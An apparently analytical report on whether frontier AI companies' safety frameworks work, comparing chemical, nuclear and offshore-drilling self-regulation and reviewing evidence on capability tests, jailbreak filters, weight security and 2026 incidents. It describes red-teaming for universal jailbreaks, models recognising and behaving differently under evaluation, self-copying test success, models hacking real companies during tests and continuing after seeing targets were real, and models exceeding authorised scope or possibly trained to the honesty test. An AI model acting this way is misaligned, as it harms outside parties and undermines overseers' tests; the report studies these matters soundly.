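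Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After 1990, non-members sped up their yearly cuts in emissions by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. In a stricter test based on firms that joined or left during the period, the gap between members and non-members in relative emissions was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore didn't insist that the code had made members worse, but they found no sign that it had made them better. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so the code would have looked like a success without the comparison to non-members.

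### Less safe for neighbours, safer for workers

Members may have differed from non-members in ways unrelated to the code. A firm that joins because it finds pollution hard to cut will make the code look less effective than it is, and a firm that was about to clean up anyway will make it look more effective. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by finding influences on a firm's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at a particular plant. In an example from their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, pressure from New Jersey regulators might make Dow Chemical more willing to join, but it wouldn't directly make Dow cut pollution in Louisiana. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another.

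A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in a shared safety code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable non-member plants. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline. The study's earlier working paper, which used fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some of its calculations. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

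The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define an accident as one that caused at least one death or put three people in hospital. A second method, which paired members with similar non-members, gave a fall of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save an estimated $180 million a year.

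The accident figures are rough. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated a fall of 5.75 per 100 plants in accidents involving production processes or breaches of the code, which is larger than their estimate for all accidents together. Still, both methods showed an improvement.

Firms bear more of the harm from an accident than from ordinary pollution, which may explain the difference. An explosion kills the firm's own workers and damages its own plant, while legal emissions mostly harm people who live nearby. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) examined 92 accidents at chemical firms and refineries between 1980 and 2000. On average, the responsible firm's shares lost about 1 per cent of their expected value within five days, and a further 2.6 per cent if an employee died. These results fit the earlier condition that agreement is better evidence when firms have enough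 at stake.

Barnett and King also measured how much an accident at one chemical firm lowered other chemical firms' share prices. This effect grew after Bhopal and shrank after Responsible Care began. The code apparently reassured investors, but the studies of emissions give people living near the plants little reason to be reassured.

### Adding outside auditors

The industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by pointing to reforms. It had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed third-party certification, which let researchers test the most common suggestion for improving weak codes.

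Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared accidents at 1,136 member and non-member plants before and after the change to third-party certification, using data from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no statistically significant effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are uncommon, so the first study could have missed a modest benefit, but emissions are easier to measure and the result was the same.

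Auditors can only check a firm against the standard they are given. If a code requires a plant to have a system for reducing waste, an auditor may confirm that the system exists even though the plant produces as much waste as before. If the developer of Alder, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, promised only "appropriate" filters in its framework, an auditor checking its compliance would face the same problem.

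### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in 1979 frightened American nuclear companies, and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which writes standards and sends teams to inspect every plant. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), continued its own inspections.

James Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, explained in a presentation how the institute works. Led by one executive, William Lee of Duke Power, the industry made membership compulsory by ultimatum. Staff from other companies join the inspections, so people who run similar plants learn about a plant's weaknesses. INPO aims for excellence and leaves minimum compliance to the regulator. Its chief executive comes from outside the industry, and its board members are expected to criticise their peers.

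Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), credits the institute with transforming safety at American nuclear plants. The title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who realised after Three Mile Island that an accident at any plant would affect all of them. According to King and Lenox's summary of Rees's account, it also helped that there were few companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

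Insurance strengthened this common interest. Jack Devanney, a blogger critical of the NRC, argues that US liability law made the plants in effect one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), one nuclear executive said the companies "sink or swim together", and that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately". INPO's arrangement with the NRC has lasted, and the two jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

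The evidence for INPO's effect is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care, even though INPO has the better reputation. Rees's book is a case study, and much of the other praise comes from people in the industry. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every firm usually joins such a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to measure. No group of American plants stayed outside INPO for comparison, and the Three Mile Island accident also put pressure on the NRC. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

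### A common standard for offshore drilling

The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, writes safety standards that oil companies use around the world. Its standards had the kind of support that makes AI developers' frameworks look credible, since technical experts wrote them, companies adopted them, and the US government turned many of them into regulations. In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven men and causing the largest oil spill in American waters.

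Industry representatives told the National Commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster that the American Petroleum Institute's (API's) standards had increasingly failed to reflect best practice and instead expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily meet (*Changing Business as Usual*, 2011). The Commission blamed API's other role as the industry's chief lobbyist. Federal rules were silent or too weak on several decisions that mattered on the rig. They had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and none for the pressure test that shows whether oil and gas can leak in.

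The Commission also found that from 2004 to 2009, American waters had more than four times as many deaths per hour worked as European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain began requiring operators to make a safety case for each installation soon after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. API resisted a similar requirement in the United States, which adopted one only after the 2010 explosion.

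Workplace culture and regulation differ between the two regions, so nobody can attribute the whole gap in death rates to API's standards. But companies that achieved much lower death rates in the North Sea could evidently do more than the American standards required. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports API's objection that a single incident should not cast doubt on the industry, but the death rates cover the six years before the explosion.

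### The four features compared

| Industry | Visible outcomes | Outside inspection | Penalties | Exposure to one another's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Yearly emissions figures for each plant, and accident reports | Not required until 2005 | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Strong for reputation after Bhopal |
| Nuclear power | Meltdowns are very rare, so inspectors study how plants operate | INPO teams and the federal regulator | A report to the regulator, and possibly a shutdown | Very strong, through public opinion, regulation and insurance |
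| US offshore drilling before 2010 | Deaths and blowouts on record | A federal regulator that relied on industry standards | None for matters the rules left out | Felt mainly after large spills |
| Frontier AI | Jailbreaks are visible, but there is no record of catastrophic misuse | Mostly at the developer's invitation | Fines in some places, but none from other developers | Partial, and relative-risk clauses weaken it |

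Frontier developers look more like the chemical firms of the 1990s than the nuclear operators on inspection and penalties. They write their own targets and mostly judge their own compliance, though California can fine a company for breaking its framework. Andrew King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan would need the same checks and outside pressure. API's example is also a warning against having one organisation both write the standards and lobby for the industry.

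A dozen AI developers whose staff know one another can watch each other more easily than 1,500 chemical companies can. But nuclear operators faced limited competition, while AI developers compete intensely for customers and may be reluctant to show a rival's engineers how their safeguards work.

AI developers differ most from nuclear operators in how they respond to a careless competitor. A nuclear operator that saw another plant cutting corners had reason to fear for its own business and press for improvement. Under a relative-risk clause, an AI developer that sees a rival cutting corners may loosen its own safeguards. AI developers would have more reason to press one another for improvement if the testing incidents of 2026 led to restrictions on all of them, or if they had to share the cost of a disaster through insurance.

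### The missing accident record

A developer could fairly reply that the AI industry is too new for these comparisons. The accident study of Responsible Care covered nearly 3,000 plants over 14 years, or up to about 41,000 plant-years. Twelve AI companies have had frameworks for two or three years, which amounts to about 30 company-years, with no catastrophe of the kind the frameworks address. Even with the much larger chemical record, estimates of the code's effect on accidents differed more than fourfold. Critics therefore can't show that today's frameworks have failed as Responsible Care did on pollution.

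This reply limits what other industries can prove about AI, but it is no reason to assume that the frameworks work. Officials recommended Responsible Care as a model before researchers had good evidence on it, and a United Nations summit recognised it in 2002, two years after King and Lenox published their results. Official approval of the AI frameworks could be mistaken in the same way, and the mistake would take longer to find without outcome data.

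Because meltdowns are rare, nuclear inspectors examine how plants are run day to day. AI inspectors could likewise examine how a developer tests its models, controls access to weights and responds to jailbreaks, but they would have to choose their measures carefully. BP, which operated the well beneath Deepwater Horizon, reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. During that period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and investigators found that BP had measured and rewarded preventing personal injuries rather than major accidents. The share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses could mislead inspectors in the same way.

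## Whether the shared safeguards have been shown to work

Researchers have no record of catastrophes to study, so they have to judge AI developers' safeguards mainly from experiments and staged attacks. They have tested filters extensively and run one large laboratory trial relevant to capability thresholds. Outsiders still depend heavily on developers' own reports to assess weight security and governance review.

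### Written tests and laboratory work

A capability threshold is useful only if tests can show when a model has crossed it. Low scores on written biology questions could once rule out danger, but by early 2025 models were scoring too high for that. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), and models now outperform experts on most such tests. But a high score doesn't show whether a novice could use the model's knowledge in a laboratory.

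*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without technical instruction on tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their safety filters, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

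The main measure was whether a participant finished three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so, which is not a meaningful difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

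Two studies of written and computer-based work with models from about the same period found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus.

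| Study | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Writing a feasible laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of success | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Hong and colleagues | A typical task in a real laboratory | 1.42 times as likely to succeed | 0.74 to 2.62 |

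The ratios measure slightly different things, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. Novices with AI even beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. Evidently, having good instructions doesn't make someone good at carrying them out in a laboratory. People also get less out of a model than it can offer. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, and 40 per cent of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded a picture.

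In mid-2025, written tests overstated how much AI helped novices at the laboratory bench. A developer that relied on those tests would have erred towards caution, but Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't show that the caution was unnecessary. They calculated that, because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. An 80 per cent chance would have required more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

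The trial also gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. But they had only four hours' training in using AI and could work on the tasks only during sessions, which may have made other things harder.

Whether these results put the models over a threshold depends on how much help the threshold requires. The trial makes it unlikely that the models multiplied a novice's success on a typical task by more than 2.6. If a company set its threshold at a fivefold increase, the models would probably fall below it, but if the threshold were a 1.5-fold increase, the result would leave the question open. Most frameworks say only "meaningful" or "significant" help, so even the best experiment in the field can't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold.

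Success in the laboratory does not translate directly into danger to the public. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent after they learned the trial's results. The median would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, so even a fivefold effect in the laboratory would only about double their initial estimate. Nobody can check these estimates, which are judgements.

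The trial took eight weeks, not counting preparation, and four new frontier models came out during it. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, therefore proposed running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a major biology benchmark, and skilled staff were harder to find than funding. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do for a model whose weights anyone can download.

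This evidence comes partly from the same small group of people and organizations as the frameworks. One of the trial's senior authors works at METR, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. The result also surprised most of the people who had worried about the risk, so a shared bias is unlikely to explain it.

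### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did best.

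Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell tests from real conversations when asked, which doesn't show that models think about it unprompted. Some do, and Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later. The researchers also had to correct their scores for real conversations, because about 11 per cent of the variation depended on which company's model had written the replies.

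*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In one set of experiments on open-weight models, prompting a model to reason that it was in a test barely changed its answers. In another, by Schoen and colleagues, models took fewer covert actions when researchers inserted reasoning about being evaluated. Suppressing such reasoning made covert behaviour more common, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). Some of the improvement developers see after safety training may therefore come from models getting better at spotting tests. A model's written reasoning may not reveal this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that, after learning about evaluations in training, models can behave more safely without ever mentioning them.

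This matters more for tests of how a model behaves than for tests of what it can do, because a model would have to underperform on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but in testing up to October 2025 it found no evidence of models attempting it unprompted. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Thresholds are therefore less trustworthy for more capable models, which need them most.

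### Filters under attack

Some of the most detailed public evidence about any element the frameworks share concerns Anthropic's classifiers, which are small AI programs that monitor conversations and block help with weapons. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, all at Anthropic, hired people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats the safeguards on most forbidden questions. The attackers had eight such questions. An answer counted as harmful if it had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and an attack counted as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five questions.

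In 695,000 attempts, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous generation of classifiers. Four of them worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. In 226,000 attempts on a new design, they found two serious weaknesses, one of which worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. The improvement is uncertain because these counts are small. If the two systems were equally strong, a difference in serious weaknesses at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

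Later versions were much cheaper to run. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the final version that made the model answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The final version also flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for the classifiers that Anthropic published in 2025. If filters are cheaper and flag less ordinary traffic, a firm has less reason to loosen them when a competitor loosens its own.

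But a footnote in the same paper weakens the result. The paid attackers had also failed to find an attack that fully defeated the version just before the final one. Experts outside the paid programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The earlier result had depended on who was attacking, and the same may be true of the result for the final version, which Anthropic tested itself.

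The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, across many companies. But it also reports that finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert effort for one model as for another released six months earlier. The UK government described this as an increase from minutes to several hours, and said protection still varies across companies. The increase is an achievement, but several hours isn't long for someone willing to spend months on a weapon. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

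Attackers also succeed more often when they can keep trying. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) used developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker writes inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. Success rates had been falling, but sophisticated attackers still got through about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7 per cent of the time, so a developer could truthfully say that the same model resists about 93 per cent of attacks.

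Of the ordinary users in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent also reported little difficulty in getting information with possible dangerous uses. This is weaker evidence against filters than it seems, because legitimate biologists ask many of the same questions and a good filter should let those questions through. Also, only 11 per cent of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under its stricter Level 3 safeguards.

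No filter can protect a model whose weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, even a perfect filter on a closed model would keep a given ability from the public for less than a year, unless the developers of open models also act. The delay would help if governments and laboratories used it to prepare.

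### Security for model weights

Tests of weight security are harder to publish than tests of filters. A company can invite outsiders to attack its chatbot, but describing the weaknesses in its network would help people steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported adopting stronger security in 2025 along with new filters.

Outside auditors can certify a company's information security against general standards such as ISO 27001. Certification shows that the company controls access and keeps records in an orderly way, but not that it could withstand a foreign intelligence service. The absence of a known theft is also weak evidence of security, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and a skilled thief would try to hide the traces.

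xAI claims that its security can stop a motivated attacker without state backing. Outsiders could judge claims like this from the results of a staged theft, in which professional attackers would get a fixed budget and several months to copy a dummy file stored and guarded like real weights. Companies may already run such exercises privately. They could publish the time allowed and the outcome without revealing any weakness.

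Attackers are also getting stronger. In 2023, AI models could barely complete hacking tasks that need a year of experience. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested the first model that could complete tasks normally requiring more than ten years. Security that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2023 may not stop a gang that can now use such a model.

The models themselves are another concern, since some run inside the company's own network. Between 2023 and 2025, models' success rate on the institute's simplified tests of copying themselves rose from 5 to 60 per cent. The institute saw no sign of models trying to do this on their own, but a security standard based only on human thieves would not cover the risk of a model copying itself.

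### Whether review changes decisions

The clearest public sign that governance review affects outcomes came in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. The companies acted on that kind of uncertainty, as the frameworks directed.

It is harder to show that the review caused the decision. These companies were also under pressure from governments, the press and their own staff, and might have added the filters anyway. Nobody can compare them with similar companies that had no review, the way King and Lenox compared chemical plants inside and outside Responsible Care.

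A review is also only as good as its reviewers' judgement. Before the laboratory trial ended, Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to predict how many novices would finish the three core tasks.

| Who predicted | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts (median) | 8% | 16% |
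| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A committee judging a biological risk would naturally consult virologists, but their forecasts were furthest from the result. They may underestimate how hard their work is for someone who has never done it, though with only 17 of them, the difference between the groups could be chance. The median respondent expected about 21 people in the AI group to succeed, and four did. After respondents saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved closer together. Review committees might also become more consistent if they had regular trial results, but with only days or weeks before a release, they will usually have to decide without them.

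### The testing incidents of 2026

Between late July and mid-September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that its models had broken into outside computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. All four cases involved the same contractor, Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for developers before release. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes a typical test, in which Irregular instructs a model to carry out a cyberattack and tells it that the environment is safe, often with no internet connection. In the tests that went wrong, a configuration error had left the connection open.

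Anthropic gave the most detail. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found six, or about one in 23,500, that had compromised three organisations. Meta said one of its models had hacked another company, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google was the last to confirm a case, in which its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May.

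The safeguard that failed was containment, the measures that keep a model's actions inside the test. Constantin (2026) argued in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the pattern was mostly one problem at one supplier, which is less alarming than four companies separately losing control of four models. Irregular said that no model had escaped from an isolated environment or done anything sophisticated, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian report based on CNBC. Some specialists thought the severity was exaggerated because the models had been told to find and exploit weaknesses. But StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* pointed out that someone should have been watching the outside traffic and stopped the test at once.

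In four of Anthropic's six runs, Claude eventually met evidence that the system it was attacking was real, and carried on. In two of these, it reasoned that the real company was part of the exercise. In the studies of test awareness, models tended to behave better when they believed they were being tested. Here the same belief apparently made Claude behave worse, because a model told to attack a simulated target has little reason to hold back. Li and colleagues had listed this effect among the ways that awareness can distort a test. Developers therefore can't assume that a model behaves at least as well in tests as it does in real use.

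None of METR's nine shared elements covers containing a model during testing. Capability thresholds trigger stronger safeguards only after testing has shown what a model can do. Deployment mitigations mainly apply to customers' use, and some frameworks call for testing versions that rarely refuse requests, which are more dangerous than the released model. Weight security protects against theft but doesn't necessarily contain the model's actions. Governance review focuses on whether to develop or release a model.

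Some frameworks may still address this in their details, and a general promise of good security could reasonably cover it. METR's list would also miss a safeguard that appeared only in later frameworks. But its omission from the common elements is striking, because Anthropic modelled its levels on biosafety rules, which are largely about keeping an organism inside the laboratory while people work on it.

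If the firms had copied one another, one would expect them to share the same gap. The four incidents are weaker evidence of copying than they seem, because one contractor's mistake could have reached all four companies even if each had written its framework alone. Only a few organisations have the skill to do this kind of testing. Antena 3 quoted the head of AI at Von, another start-up, who named METR and Apollo Research as other such testers and said that companies want outside testers so that they don't mark their own work. Outside testing is one of the reforms that critics of the frameworks most often ask for, but here it left four competitors exposed to the same contractor's mistakes.

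Containment seems to have failed in other settings besides Irregular. According to The Blaze, OpenAI had already disclosed a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This fits with developers copying one another, but it also fits with Knight and Leveson's experiment, which suggests that people working separately tend to overlook the same difficult thing. Until recently, a model under test could do little harm outside the test, so even a careful author had little reason to write a clause about such harm.

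The industry responded unevenly to the failure. Anthropic reviewed its past test runs only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so its routine oversight of the tests had apparently missed the problem. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the contractor would not say whether other clients were affected. Google confirmed its case six weeks later, although Irregular says it had told the relevant developers in late July. Irregular's account of the error, published on 14 August, did not give the total number of attacks on real systems. Irregular also said it was preparing guidance on containing such tests, which could quickly replace the bad practice the tests had spread.

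### Evidence, gaps and the studies that would settle them

| Element | Evidence that it works | Main gap | What study would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds and evaluations | Tests measure knowledge well, and developers added safeguards in 2025 when results were unclear | Written tests overstated help in the laboratory, and few thresholds say how much help counts | Regular trials with current models and more than 300 people in each group, to find which quick tests predict the results |
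| Deployment mitigations | Some jailbreaks now take experts hours instead of minutes | The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and protection varies by company | The same skilled attackers spending the same number of hours on every company's filters, with the times published |
| Weight security | Developers report stronger measures | Outsiders can't tell which attackers the measures would stop | A staged theft of dummy weights, with an outside body publishing the attackers' budget, time and success |
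| Governance review | Several companies strengthened safeguards after inconclusive tests in 2025 | No comparison shows that review caused the change, and experts misjudged the laboratory trial | Company committees and independent panels judging the same anonymous cases, then a comparison of their decisions with later trial results |
| Containment during testing (not one of METR's nine elements) | Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed compromised outside systems | One contractor's error affected four developers, and nobody stopped the runs in time | Unannounced drills in which a test model can reach a decoy outside system, to see whether staff notice and stop it |

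## Whether firms do what their frameworks say

Filters that do well in tests don't protect anyone if a company launches a model without them, and outsiders rarely see how companies decide whether to use them. A few of these decisions have become public since 2025 because the company announced them, a watchdog group noticed them, or a model broke into someone else's computers.

### Steps that cost the company something

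Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the clearest case of a framework changing a launch. The company could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic training make CBRN weapons, and its policy required it to treat such a model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with its Level 3 security measures and filters, which use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions.

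The staff who made that decision had reasons to decide the other way. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, has said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks breaches of AI companies' safety policies. Outsiders mostly cannot check whether he is right.

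OpenAI treats its recent models as High for biology and releases them with the matching safeguards. In February 2026 it rated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, High for cyberattacks for the first time. The rating was cautious, since OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Within days, however, critics questioned whether OpenAI had applied everything the rating required.

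At Critical, the top level in its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. In August 2026, when Astra was approaching Critical for cyberattacks, OpenAI paused some internal work on it until stronger security controls were in place. The company said tightening its security had taken "substantial engineering work", according to Fortune (2026). In September it rated Astra Critical and limited access to the model's full hacking abilities.

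The August pause resembles what the framework prescribes, but it covered only some of the work on Astra. Whether OpenAI fully complied depends on when it settled its standards for Critical models and whether development continued before then. Outsiders would need the company's dated internal records to check.

OpenAI took other costly steps that its framework did not clearly require. It paused some training in August and again in September, and it shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the successor had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These steps responded mainly to how models had behaved, whereas the framework's rule on halting depends on a model's capabilities. At most, they followed from the framework's more general requirement to protect against misaligned models.

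Anthropic also went beyond the text of its framework in 2026. Its Mythos model could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute discusses it among systems that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. In June, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so none of its thresholds required this caution. Within days of the release, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 on national security grounds.

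Leading developers are evidently willing to make sacrifices for safety sometimes, but it is less clear that their frameworks make them do so. A company that restricts one model at its own discretion can leave the next one unrestricted, and a rival with the same framework may never choose to restrict a model.

### Disputed releases

The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned one of the protections that OpenAI's framework attaches to a High rating for cyberattacks. This protection is meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without it. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the protection only for models that can also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new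 AI safety law*). Its tests and internal advisory group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, though the company also said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect tests.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the wording was clear, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with him. OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but it published this interpretation in the safety report for the model that benefited from it. A rule will rarely stop a release if the company can decide what the rule means on the day of that release.

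OpenAI's defence was harder to apply to the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, which reportedly worked on their own for days. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Several experts told Nolan that the attack appeared to meet the definition of Critical. A model can meet it either by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models at Critical. He added that OpenAI might be able to argue otherwise, because the definition mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind.

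OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. If the models were Critical in July, the framework required a halt weeks before OpenAI publicly rated any model Critical.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes how it tested a model. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a card in August. At the time xAI had only a draft framework, which Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, so the omission broke an industry habit more clearly than a rule of xAI's own.

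In August 2025, xAI published its full framework, which set a limit of 50 per cent on dishonest answers in the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model, but the framework used the test to judge the risk of losing control of a model, and that risk is arguably greater for a coding model that acts on its own. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this figure an honesty rate but also places it just below the threshold, so it is presumably the share of dishonest answers. The score may be one point under the limit by chance, or because xAI trained the model with the test in mind.

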